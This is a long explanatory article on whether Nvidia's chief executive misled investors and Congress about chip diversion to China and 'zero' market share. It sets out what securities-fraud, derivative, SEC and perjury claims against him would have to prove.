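By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to PC Gamer. That would total 750,000 chips, but few shipped at first. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 after eight months of licensing, and that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong.

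So Nvidia sold to a company that the Pentagon associates with China's military, and the US government gave permission. This supports Warren's criticism of the Trump administration more than her claim that Huang lied. But it makes his reassurance less convincing, because neither he nor the officials who approved the sale can control what Tencent does with the computing power.

### Can a forecast be a lie?

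People can lie by making a prediction they don't believe, even though the prediction can't be false when they make it, because the event hasn't happened yet. A homeowner who tells a buyer that the cellar won't flood is lying if he expects it to flood next winter. If he pumped water out of it last spring, he is also misleading the buyer about the past, since anyone would take his forecast to mean that he knew of no recent floods.

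In his CNN answer, Huang also made a claim about the present, that China's military did not need Nvidia's chips, and implied that he knew of no serious effort to get them. The procurement records make both doubtful. To show that he lied, Warren would need evidence that he had seen such records, or that someone at Nvidia had warned him, before 13 July 2025. She offered none. He may well have believed his own argument, which he and his company had been making for months and which served their interests.

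Huang's written testimony to the Senate fits poorly with that argument. He wrote that he "of course" knew China wanted the most advanced AI chips, as every other global power does, and he did not distinguish between the country and its military. The "of course" suggests that he had known this for a long time, but he also said that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, which suggests that he learned late. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that he always knew China wanted the chips for its companies but underestimated its military.

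In the published exchanges from the hearing, no senator reads the CNN remark to Huang and asks whether he had believed it. Kim came closest when he asked about cloud customers who might have links to China's military. Huang told him that knowing the end users was a real problem, which offers little reassurance.

### What "dropped to zero" counts

On 1 June 2026, Warren challenged the market-share claim in a letter to Teter and Brooke Seawell, who chairs Nvidia's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the company's accounts. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, she quotes Huang as saying in an interview that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". She dates the interview to 30 April 2026.

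Huang had said much the same to investors in October 2025, when he told a conference held by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, that "at the moment, we are 100% out of China" and that Nvidia "went from 95% market share to 0%". Ma (2025) reports that he also urged Washington to think about which policies helped America before adopting ones that hurt other people. The lost market was his best example of how export controls were harming an American company.

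The figure covers direct sales of Nvidia's data centre AI chips after the April 2025 ban. It leaves out AI chips that Chinese companies had bought before the ban and products that Nvidia could still sell in China, such as graphics cards for games. It also leaves out chips that a company in another country buys and rents to Chinese users.

Measured that way, zero was about right. Even Culper Research, an investment firm that accuses Nvidia of hiding its dependence on China, says there were "essentially no direct compute sales" after the ban. Nvidia's licensed H200 deliveries had made the figure outdated by September 2026, but Huang had already made both statements.

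Nvidia as a whole was not "100% out of China", according to its own accounts. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, its revenue from customers with a billing address in China was $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). This doesn't contradict the claim about AI chips, because the $2.8 billion covers all of Nvidia's products. Some of those products may also have been used outside China, because a billing address is only where the customer receives the invoice.

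Customers in Singapore accounted for much more in the same quarter, $10.1 billion, up 80% from a year earlier. This figure is even harder to interpret because, according to Nvidia, the products almost always went elsewhere, and 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips billed to Singapore came from customers based in the United States.

That leaves at most about $100 million for everyone else billed there in that quarter, which seems too little to include a customer as big as Megaspeed. Megaspeed mostly bought finished servers, and Nvidia would have recorded its own sale under whichever company bought the chips from it. Trade records that Culper cites show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of products between December 2024 and January 2026, of which $4.0 billion came from the server maker Aivres Systems. Nvidia's geographical breakdown could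 therefore be accurate and still be of little use to an investor trying to gauge Chinese demand.

### The short seller's estimate

Culper, which published its report on 13 May 2026, is a short seller. It borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before it has to return them. Culper disclosed that it makes money if Nvidia's share price falls, and a frightening report can help cause that. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reprints the report's summary and introduction.

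Culper estimates that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 25 January 2026. It counts both smuggled chips and chips that buyers in Southeast Asia provide to Chinese users. Its evidence comes from several kinds of source:

- Megaspeed's accounts show its balance sheet growing from $33 million to $3.0 billion during 2024, almost entirely because of $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from a source they don't name.
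- Malaysian filings from June 2024 show Speedmatrix pledging its whole business as collateral to a Singapore company whose parent is Alibaba. Culper concludes that Alibaba was secretly financing Megaspeed.
- Trade records show what Speedmatrix imported and from whom. Culper says the Chinese state owns a third of its main supplier, Aivres.
- An unnamed former Nvidia employee guessed that China still accounted for 20% to 40% of the data centre business after the April ban.

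Much of this can be checked. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, a company's blog post, makes the fair point that readers should consider Culper's financial interest first, but that Culper's most important evidence comes from public filings and a federal indictment. The post also warns that estimates of China's share use different definitions of revenue and of exposure to China.

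The 20% figure is much less well supported. Culper's summary doesn't show how it was calculated, and the transactions it describes add up to far too little. Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for one quarter of that year, most of it from data centres, so a fifth of annual compute revenue must be tens of billions of dollars. Speedmatrix's imports come to $4.6 billion over fourteen months. Adding the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro smuggling case and $500 million from the server maker Giga Computing gives less than $8 billion, even if none of it overlaps. Server prices also include other companies' parts and the assembler's profit, so Nvidia's revenue from these machines would have been lower.

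Other channels may well account for the rest, and Culper believes there are many, but readers have to take a large part of the estimate on trust. The estimate may also include lawful, direct sales that investors knew about, because fiscal 2026 began about ten weeks before the April ban and Nvidia could still sell H20s directly during that time. If Culper counted those sales, they make up some of its 20%.

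When Culper's report came out, Benzinga, a financial news service, said it had asked Nvidia for comment. The report quotes Nvidia's existing position that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had "no China shareholders". Culper answers that a company can have no Chinese shareholders and still run on Chinese money. If Culper is right about Alibaba, Nvidia's description was accurate but left out the Chinese money, which investors most needed to know about. That would not establish whether Nvidia knew about the money.

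Culper also quotes an unnamed Megaspeed employee who said that Huang visited data centres linked to the company every few months, always with people from Alibaba. The claim rests on this one source, and Culper profits if readers believe it. If true, it would suggest that Huang knew who was using the chips. Huang told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but that answer does not address whether it was renting them to Alibaba.

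Huang also gave a broader assurance about diversion in November 2025, when he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Warren's June letter cites a Bloomberg video dated 20 November in the same footnote as Huang's denial in Taipei. The November assurance came six months after the similar one in Taipei, so Huang had had much longer to learn that it was wrong. By then *The New York Times* had disclosed the Megaspeed investigation, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, whichever of the disputed dates is correct. Huang was more careful in November, claiming only that Nvidia had found no diversion, but his quoted answer doesn't mention the crates that, by Teter's account, Megaspeed had kept closed.

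### How zero can be 20%

The numbers in this example are invented. A chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips a year. It sells none to China, $80 billion to customers with no Chinese business, and $20 billion to cloud companies in Malaysia and Singapore. The cloud companies rent $15 billion worth of those chips to Chinese internet companies and secretly send the other $5 billion worth to China.

Nvidia can truthfully report that its direct sales to China are zero, but Chinese demand supports 20% of its revenue. Only a quarter of that 20% involves smuggling.

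An investor who hears that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is "zero" might take it to mean that the company no longer depends on China. She might also think the market is worth $20 billion a year and that Nvidia could one day win it back.

| What happens next | Revenue she expects | Revenue the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| China reopens to direct sales | $120 billion | $100 billion, because the same buyers stop renting abroad |
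| The US stops both the rentals and the smuggling | $100 billion | $80 billion |

She hopes for a gain that the company already has and overlooks a loss that it could suffer. Both mistakes make her willing to pay too much for the shares.

Culper makes this argument about Nvidia. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Stock Draws Attention As Culper Research Takes Short Position* reports that the firm warned of a revenue shortfall of more than $30 billion, when many analysts saw China as a possible source of extra growth. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since made the third row of the table more realistic because it requires licences for some of these rentals.

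The example leaves out that Nvidia's customers have wanted more chips than it can supply. If Washington cut off the Southeast Asian buyers, Nvidia could probably sell many of the chips meant for them to someone else. The loss would then be less than the example's $20 billion, and perhaps close to nothing.

Even so, this claim matters more directly to investors than Huang's other disputed statements. His remark about China's military was an argument about national security, and a shareholder who disagreed with it could still value the company correctly. Estimates of future sales depend directly on the "zero" figure, and investors can't easily check it because Nvidia's accounts don't show who finally uses the chips. In June, Warren wrote of "the risk posed to investors" and asked whether the audit committee considered the diversion of billions of dollars of products a material risk. She also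 asked what records the committee had received to support the company's claims of "no evidence".

In her opening statement in December, she accused Huang of lying to investors but didn't mention the statement that best fit the charge. Huang didn't mention it in his written testimony either, and no one asks him in the published exchanges what "zero" had meant.

Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies wanted the same ones. Huang replied that America "doesn't represent 100% of the world's computing market", according to Decoding Fox News. Asked about reports that Blackwell chips had reached China, he said Nvidia would look into the reports but had no conclusions yet.

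Huang also told the committee that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send its chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. In the invented example, he would be wrong about $5 billion of chips. The other $15 billion of chips would not have been sent to China, but Chinese companies would still be using all of them.

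## What investors would have to prove to win a fraud case

Investors seeking money from Huang or Nvidia must prove much more than a lie, even though Warren could call him a liar in the Senate without proving it. This is because securities law compensates people for losses from trading at a false price.

Most private suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, issued in 1942. An investor who sues under it has to prove seven things:

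1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement.
2. The statement was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it when deciding whether to buy or sell.
3. The defendant had scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness.
4. The statement had a connection with the buying or selling of securities.
5. The investor relied on it.
6. The investor lost money.
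7. The exposure of the falsehood, and not something else, caused that loss. Lawyers call this loss causation.

Investors would have to prove that a lie caused their losses, not only that it was told. Suppose the head of a brewery tells a newspaper that none of its beer is contaminated, though he has a laboratory report showing a bad batch. He has lied, but investors have no case if the shares don't move when the report comes out. If the shares fall 10% but he also dies suddenly that morning, investors have a weak case, because his death may explain the fall. The Nvidia suits face a problem similar to the second one.

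### Who has sued so far

The investor Mark Kistenmacher sued Nvidia and Huang on 9 November 2026, the day after the board announced that Huang had acknowledged an affair. The suit is a proposed securities class action, in which one investor sues on behalf of everyone who traded the stock while it was allegedly mispriced. Four days later he widened it to cover everyone who bought the stock between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026, according to Levine (2026), *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*. By early December at least four investor suits were pending in federal court in San Francisco, and The Straits Times reported that many more were likely.

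Kistenmacher alleges that Nvidia and Huang misled investors about Megaspeed and hid Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. He also alleges undisclosed relationships with Nvidia employees who reported to the chief executive. He takes most of this from the press. He also quotes a report that authorities in Singapore found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence, which helps the defence.

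One of the statements the complaint challenges is from 9 October 2025, when Nvidia said there was "no evidence of diversion" of its chips through Megaspeed, according to Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026). The remarks in Taipei, on CNN and at the Citadel conference also fall within the period the complaint covers, so lawyers can add them to an amended complaint.

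A later version of the complaint will certainly follow. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Straits Times that the most important complaint against Nvidia hasn't been written yet. The judge must first choose a lead plaintiff, who directs the case for everyone else. The law favours whoever has the largest financial interest, usually a pension fund or another institution. Candidates have until 8 January 2027 to apply.

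Lawyers are competing to write the complaint. Frank Bottini, who is lining up clients, thought "this is a gold mine" as he watched Huang testify. Darren Robbins's firm, Robbins Geller, has a countdown clock running to the January deadline. Reed Kathrein of Hagens Berman, which is looking for institutions to represent, predicted that the case could produce one of the largest securities fraud settlements in history. Lawyers in these cases normally take a share of whatever investors recover, so all three gain if large shareholders believe the case is strong. Lipton and Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor who studies such suits, are more cautious.

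### Lies, half-truths and silence

Investors should have little trouble showing that Huang's statement in Taipei was false, because there was public evidence of diversion when he said there was no such evidence. The "counted every one" claim is nearly as easy to challenge, because Teter swore that Nvidia had not physically verified every GPU. The other disputed statements were accurate in some sense, so investors would have to show that they misled people anyway.

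The Supreme Court limited that argument in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It held unanimously that investors can't use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even when another regulation required the company to speak. They can still sue over a half-truth. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

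Huang is protected for most of the period covered by Kistenmacher's suit, because he had no general duty to tell shareholders about his intimate relationships, and someone who bought Nvidia stock in March 2025 wasn't relying on anything he had said about this one. His position changed on 29 October 2026, when he chose to tell Bloomberg that the relationship concerned Megaspeed and was "all completely normal". Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told *The New York Times* something similar: "Jensen's interactions with Ms. Huang are not unusual or unexpected." ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Shareholders Sue Company and CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reprints his comments.

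If Huang's answer to Bloomberg was a half-truth, it misled people who bought in the ten days from 29 October until the board announced the affair on 8 November, a small part of a nearly two-year period.

Investors who bought earlier would need an earlier statement that the secret made misleading. Nvidia's code of conduct is a poor candidate. In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after an internal inquiry found that he had broken the company's standards of business conduct. The shares fell, and investors sued over HP's published ethics code. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in San Francisco, rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of conduct sets out aspirations and is not a promise that every executive will live up to them.

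The half-truth argument is stronger for the assurance of 9 October 2025. If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed that June, as the government says, it was reassuring the public about a customer without mentioning that it had already cut that customer off. If Teter is right that the block came in October, it may have come after the statement. Whether one of the main statements in the suit was misleading could therefore depend on the disputed date.

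Investors would argue that Huang's claim of "zero" share of the Chinese market was also a half-truth, because it left out the chips Chinese companies were renting abroad. Nvidia could reply that "market share" usually means sales, and that nobody asked about rentals.

### When the statement is an opinion

An honest opinion isn't fraud just because it turns out to be wrong. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), investors can challenge an opinion if the speaker didn't hold it, if it contained a false fact, or if the speaker left out something about its basis that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. As an example of such an omission, the Court described a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The company may sincerely believe this, but the statement could still mislead investors, who would assume that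 somebody had checked. *Omnicare* concerned a different securities law, but the Ninth Circuit also applies its test to claims under Rule 10b-5.

Huang's remark that Americans "don't have to worry" about China's military was mostly opinion. He probably believed it, so investors would have to show that he knew of facts that undercut it, such as the procurement records.

"There's no evidence" is a statement of fact. But when Huang defended himself in the Senate by saying that Nvidia's investigations had not convinced it about Megaspeed, he made the denial sound more like an opinion. He might still be liable, because an investor who hears a chief executive's opinion about smuggling will assume that the company has investigated thoroughly, and would want to know if a customer had refused to open its crates.

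### Does it matter that he was talking to reporters?

A remark to a reporter can count as a statement to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the leading Supreme Court case on materiality, one of the disputed statements was a company president's denial in a Cleveland newspaper that merger talks were under way. Courts generally ask whether investors could be expected to use what the company said publicly. Bloomberg's customers are mostly people who trade securities, so Huang would struggle to argue that he didn't expect investors to read his remarks to Bloomberg.

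He could more plausibly argue that some remarks, such as those in Taipei and on CNN, were about politics. But investors listen when Nvidia's head makes political arguments, because export policy affects the company's sales, and the rule can apply even if he wasn't addressing them.

Only people who bought or sold shares can sue under the rule. Someone who bought Nvidia shares in 2020 and still holds them may have lost a lot of money in November 2026, but she can't sue on the grounds that a remark in 2025 persuaded her to keep them.

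### What a reasonable investor would care about

The claim about China is the easiest to call material, because investors use market share to estimate future sales. Whether diversion was material is less clear. The $4.6 billion of products that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported over fourteen months would be less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue for a period that long, based on the company's forecast of $54 billion for one quarter. Losing that customer wouldn't worry many shareholders. The greater danger is that Washington would respond to smuggling with tighter rules or large penalties, and under *Basic* a jury can weigh both how likely that response was and how much damage it would do.

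The remark about China's military would be hardest to connect with the value of a share, except as a hint about future export controls.

Nvidia could argue that an affair is private and has nothing to do with selling chips. Investors would answer that the shares rose 31% on the day Huang came back. If he is worth that much to the company, a secret that could make him lose his job is important. But Nvidia can also use the 31% rise against investors in arguing about why the shares fell.

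### What Huang knew

Proving scienter is usually the hardest part of a fraud case, and Congress made it harder in 1995. Investors must now state specific facts in the complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter, before they can make the company hand over its internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court said the inference must be "at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation. The judge compares the two, and investors meet this standard if they are equally compelling.

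The public evidence makes it somewhat more likely that Huang innocently inflated a narrow claim into a broad one in Taipei than that he deliberately lied. If so, a complaint based on the Taipei sentence alone should fail. It might survive on a theory of severe recklessness, since Nvidia had mocked the smuggling reports two weeks earlier and Huang gave no sign of having checked them. But carelessness isn't enough in the Ninth Circuit, which requires that the risk of misleading people be so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

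Scienter, or a guilty state of mind, looks much easier to prove for what Jensen Huang told Bloomberg about Alice Huang, because he knew about his own affair. His and Teter's conflicting accounts matter more for what he said about Megaspeed. The Ninth Circuit generally requires proof that the person who made the statement had the guilty state of mind, so investors can't simply combine Teter's knowledge with Jensen Huang's words. Teter's testimony that he told him about the block "right away" helps investors because, if true, it means Jensen Huang knew about the block when he vouched for Megaspeed.

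The Straits Times writes that investors will have to establish that Jensen Huang knew Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. They would need this to prove that he knowingly hid a spy, but not to prove that he gave a misleading answer about the relationship or falsely denied having evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia has both won and lost this argument before. In 2011 a judge dismissed a suit over what it had said about defective chips because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

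In a later suit, investors said that Nvidia executives had understated how much of the gaming business depended on cryptocurrency miners. In 2017 and 2018 these miners were buying Nvidia's gaming chips to do calculations that earned them new digital coins. Demand then collapsed. Nvidia cut its forecast on 15 November 2018, Huang spoke of a "crypto hangover", and the shares lost 28.5% in two days, as the Federalist Society recounts.

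Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed that case in March 2021. Fishman (2021), in *Unproven scienter dooms investors cryptocurrency complaint*, explains that the investors had failed to connect specific facts about crypto revenue to what the executives had said. The Ninth Circuit partly reversed the dismissal two years later in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023). It held that the investors had adequately alleged that both Huang and Colette Kress, the finance chief, made false or misleading statements, but that they had adequately alleged only Huang did so knowingly or recklessly. The judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they did not find that Huang had committed fraud.

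The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal in June 2024 but dismissed it that December without deciding it. This left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place and let the suit go ahead in the trial court. The investors had spent six years getting to that stage and still had to prove their case. They got that far partly because former employees said Huang closely followed detailed sales data. The investors suing over Megaspeed will want similar witnesses from Nvidia's compliance staff.

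### What the senators add

For now, investors can cite the hearing. Lipton thinks the scepticism of members of Congress "could help contribute to an inference" that the company's statements were false and that Huang acted intentionally. A judge has to consider a complaint as a whole, and one that quotes lawmakers of both parties may seem less speculative.

Senator Ricketts's statement that he didn't believe a word Huang said is an opinion about a witness. Ricketts wasn't in Taipei and couldn't know what Huang was thinking there. If the case reached trial, a judge probably wouldn't let the jury hear that opinion, because jurors decide for themselves whom to believe.

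The answers are far more useful to investors than the accusations. Lawyers can compare Huang's "quite a bit later" with Teter's "right away", and they can quote his admission that he knew of evidence of diversion by early 2026, though the admission is less useful for the claims about 2025.

Only Warren is publicly quoted as suggesting that Huang lied to investors, though Robbins told The Straits Times that "multiple senators" had done so.

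### Relying on a price

Investors who bought Nvidia shares in 2025 don't have to show that they read the Taipei interview first, which hardly any of them could do. *Basic* lets courts presume that the price of a heavily traded stock reflects all public information, including false information, so anyone who relied on the price indirectly relied on the lie. Without this presumption, each investor would have to prove reliance separately, and a class action would be almost impossible.

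The presumption can also help Nvidia. If a stock price reflects all public information, Nvidia's already reflected the newspaper reports of smuggling. Huang's lawyers could therefore use the front-page story Warren pointed to when arguing that his denial did not mislead the market. Investors could answer that Nvidia knew more than the newspapers did, so a denial from its chief executive made the reports seem less credible.

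His claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips is harder to defend in this way, because outsiders had no means of checking it.

### Why the shares fell

Nvidia's stock swung sharply in November 2026, and news reports of the biggest swings within a day can mislead. On 9 November, for instance, the shares fell by as much as 8% but closed down about 4%. *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports the latest large fall. *Nvidia Just Had Its Best Day Since 2003 on Jensen Huang's Return* (Phillips, 2026) covers the rebound, and *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) covers the worst day before the rebound.

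| Date | News | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | First trading day after the board announced its investigation | Down 4.27%, to $178.67 | Levine |
| 10 November | Further reports about the affair | Down 5.47%, to $168.89 | Levine |
| 12 November | Nvidia disclosed Huang's resignation | Down 4.34%, to $166.19 | Levine |
| 20 November | Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting | Down 14% | Dina |
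| 23 November | The board reinstated Huang | Up 31% | Phillips |
| 4 December | Nvidia delayed its quarterly report | Down 7.8% | Inquisitr |

The shares fell about 11% between the last close before the board's announcement and the close on 12 November. They kept falling through Friday 20 November. On the next trading day, they rose to about 13% above Thursday's close.

Investors have to show how much of the fall in Nvidia's share price came from learning the truth. Losing a valuable executive also hurts shareholders, whether or not he lied to them. Klausner told The Straits Times that the decline after Huang resigned could be a serious problem for investors, because Nvidia can blame it on his departure.

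The rebound on 23 November supports him. Nobody had disproved the reports about the affair or Megaspeed by then, but Huang had his job back. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed within hours. Analyst Mandeep Singh said the rally measured the premium the market placed on Huang personally, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Surges 37% in a Single Day After Huang's Reinstatement* (2026). The 37% in the headline was the day's peak gain.

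Investors could answer that Huang left because the truth came out, so the concealment led to the loss of the chief executive. That argument is reasonable for the affair but much weaker for the claims about smuggling or market share, because nothing Nvidia has published links his departure to them.

The first two falls, on 9 and 10 November, seem more helpful to the investors' case because they came before he resigned, though the market may already have been guessing that he would go. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, news of an investigation also doesn't reveal a fraud unless a later disclosure confirms it. The same problem applies to the 14% fall on 20 November, which followed a report about an inquiry whose subject nobody could fully explain.

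Dina counts seven weeks of losses worth $2.6 trillion, which puts the start of the slide in early October, several weeks before *The New York Times* published its story about Alice Huang. The investors' experts will also have to separate the losses that came before the story from the rest.

### The 90-day limit

Congress added a further limit in 1995 because share prices often overreact to bad news and then recover. An investor's damages can't exceed the price she paid minus the average closing price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If she sells during those 90 days, the average covers only the days up to her sale.

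In a hypothetical case, a company's shares trade at $200 until the truth about a lie emerges. They close at $160 on each of the next ten trading days and at $190 on each of the fifty after that. The average closing price over those sixty days is (10 × $160 + 50 × $190) ÷ 60, or $185. A jury decides that the lie had inflated the price by $30 for everyone who bought.

| Investor | Average that applies | Limit per share | Damages per share |
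|---|---|---|---|
| Bought at $200, still holds | $185 | $15 | $15 |
| Bought at $180, still holds | $185 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bought at $200, sold at $160 on the tenth day | $160 | $40 | $30 |

If the share price had not recovered, the average would have been $160, and the first investor would have received the full $30 a share and the second $20. The investor who panicked did worst in the market and is entitled to the most.

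If a court starts counting Nvidia's 90 days on 9 November 2026, they end on 6 February 2027, so nobody can calculate the limit yet. The shares had also lost part of their recovery by December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* that they were at $139.58 around midday on 4 December, well below the closing prices Kistenmacher cites. At that price, the limit wouldn't help Nvidia much against people who had paid $180 or more.

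Nvidia shares cost about $135 when Huang made the Taipei remark in an interview. If the 90-day average price turns out higher than that, as it will if the price stays near its December level, an investor who bought the day after the interview and kept the shares would recover nothing, even after proving that Huang lied.

### Suits on the company's behalf

Some shareholders have brought derivative suits, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Steve Schnipper filed one on 18 November against Huang, Kress and several current and former directors. He alleges that Nvidia's public filings were misleading, including the proxy statements sent to shareholders before votes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes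 a claim that directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags about the alleged affair. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Another investor sued on 4 December over the decision to rehire Huang (The Straits Times, *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs*, 2026). The investor also alleges that Huang breached his duties to the company by concealing the relationship (The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*).

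Kathrein believes the derivative cases are particularly strong because the board may have failed to hold Huang accountable and took him back without fully addressing the problems. These cases avoid some difficulties of a class action, since the company could claim the cost of investigations and penalties without showing that a false statement moved its share price.

The law often protects directors who make bad decisions honestly, though, and a shareholder usually has to show that the board is too compromised to decide for itself whether to sue. The suit over the rehiring has a more awkward problem, because its plaintiff must explain how the directors harmed Nvidia with a decision that raised its market value by almost a third in one day. The best answer is probably that the price rose before anyone knew what the board's own investigation would find.

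### The SEC and the late report

The SEC would have less to prove than the investors. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, so it could largely ignore the dispute over why the shares fell. For some charges it needs to show only negligence. It can also penalise a company for leaving required information out of a filing. Under *Macquarie*, private investors can't sue over such an omission alone using the rule's ban on misleading statements.

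*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 17 November that the SEC was investigating Nvidia, including whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) says the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. The SEC has declined to comment. *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026) reported that California's attorney general was also considering action.

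In 2025 Nvidia stopped breaking down revenue by customers' billing addresses and began using the location of their headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the list. *The New York Times* says this happened after it reported on Megaspeed that October. An innocent explanation is that the new method arguably shows more clearly who the customers are. But the change also removed the Singapore figure, which investors had been watching, just as they had a new reason to. Nobody has established that the SEC is examining the change.

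On 4 December, the day after the Senate hearing, Nvidia told the SEC that its report for the quarter ending 25 October would be late, but that it would file within the permitted extension. Inquisitr reports that this was the company's first missed quarterly deadline since 2006. On 1 December, Kress had told a UBS conference that the company was "well into completing" the report.

Nvidia blamed weaknesses in its internal controls. It said senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy requires, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). It also described the independent investigation that the board announced on 8 November. Outside lawyers are examining whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke US law or company policy, and whether his relationships with several employees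 broke company policy.

They are also looking at Jay Puri, a former executive vice president, and his relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro, the server maker whose co-founder faces smuggling charges. Separately, Nvidia is re-examining whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules.

None of this proves that Nvidia's accounts are wrong. The company said it had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). But it also told investors to stop relying on its January assessment of its financial controls. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, adds that investors can no longer rely on the accounting firm PwC's audit of those controls either.

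This could be more useful to the plaintiffs than anything Huang told a reporter. The January assessment was a formal statement to investors, Nvidia has withdrawn it, and Huang knew about at least some of the relationships that management had failed to report. His lawyers could still say it never occurred to him that an affair had anything to do with financial controls, and many people would find that easy to believe. The shares fell on the day of the announcement, more than three weeks after the end of the period covered by Kistenmacher's suit, so a new complaint would have to extend that period.

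In May 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining was adding to its gaming sales. The SEC reasoned that the omission was misleading because Nvidia had disclosed that miners were driving sales in other parts of its business, which gave investors the impression that they weren't adding much to gaming sales.

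## Perjury, false statements to Congress and export-control law

Telling a reporter something false is not in itself a crime, although it can form part of securities fraud. Knowingly false testimony to Congress can be a crime whether or not anyone loses money. The laws on lying to Congress therefore apply to Huang's testimony of 1 and 3 December 2026, not to the earlier remarks he was defending. Nvidia could have broken the export rules even if no one lied.

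### The two statutes

The general federal perjury statute, section 1621 of Title 18, applies to a witness who swears to tell the truth and then wilfully states something material "which he does not believe to be true". A statement is material if it could influence the inquiry, even if it wouldn't matter to an investor. A witness who gives a wrong date but believes it is right has not committed perjury. Under an old rule of evidence, prosecutors can't prove the testimony false with one witness's word alone. They need a second witness or other evidence that supports the first, such as an email.

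Section 1001 forbids knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government, or concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", even when the speaker is not under oath. For Congress, it covers investigations and reviews that a committee conducts under its own authority, which probably includes both of Huang's appearances. It also covers statements to government departments, such as those in an export licence application. *NEW ANALYSIS* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the hearing, gives the penalty for lying to a congressional committee as up to five years in prison, which is the maximum for each offence under either statute.

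### True answers to a different question

The leading case on evasive testimony is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying about his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no, which was true by then. The lawyer asked if he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. That was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

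A jury convicted Samuel Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in Bronston v. United States (1973). It held that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. The Court said the questioning lawyer is responsible for noticing when a witness has answered a different question and for asking again.

Huang's exchange with Warren was similar. Kuo (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Lawyers Are Groaning After Yesterday*, a critical commentary by a former litigator, writes that Warren read out his Taipei remark and asked whether chips were being diverted when he made it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Warren Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'Demonstrably Lied to Congress'*, Huang said that the reports he knew of "largely, were related to Megaspeed", and that "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China". Warren had asked about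 all of Nvidia's chips, but Huang answered about one customer. If he believed what he said about that customer, the answer can't be perjury, even if it left a misleading impression.

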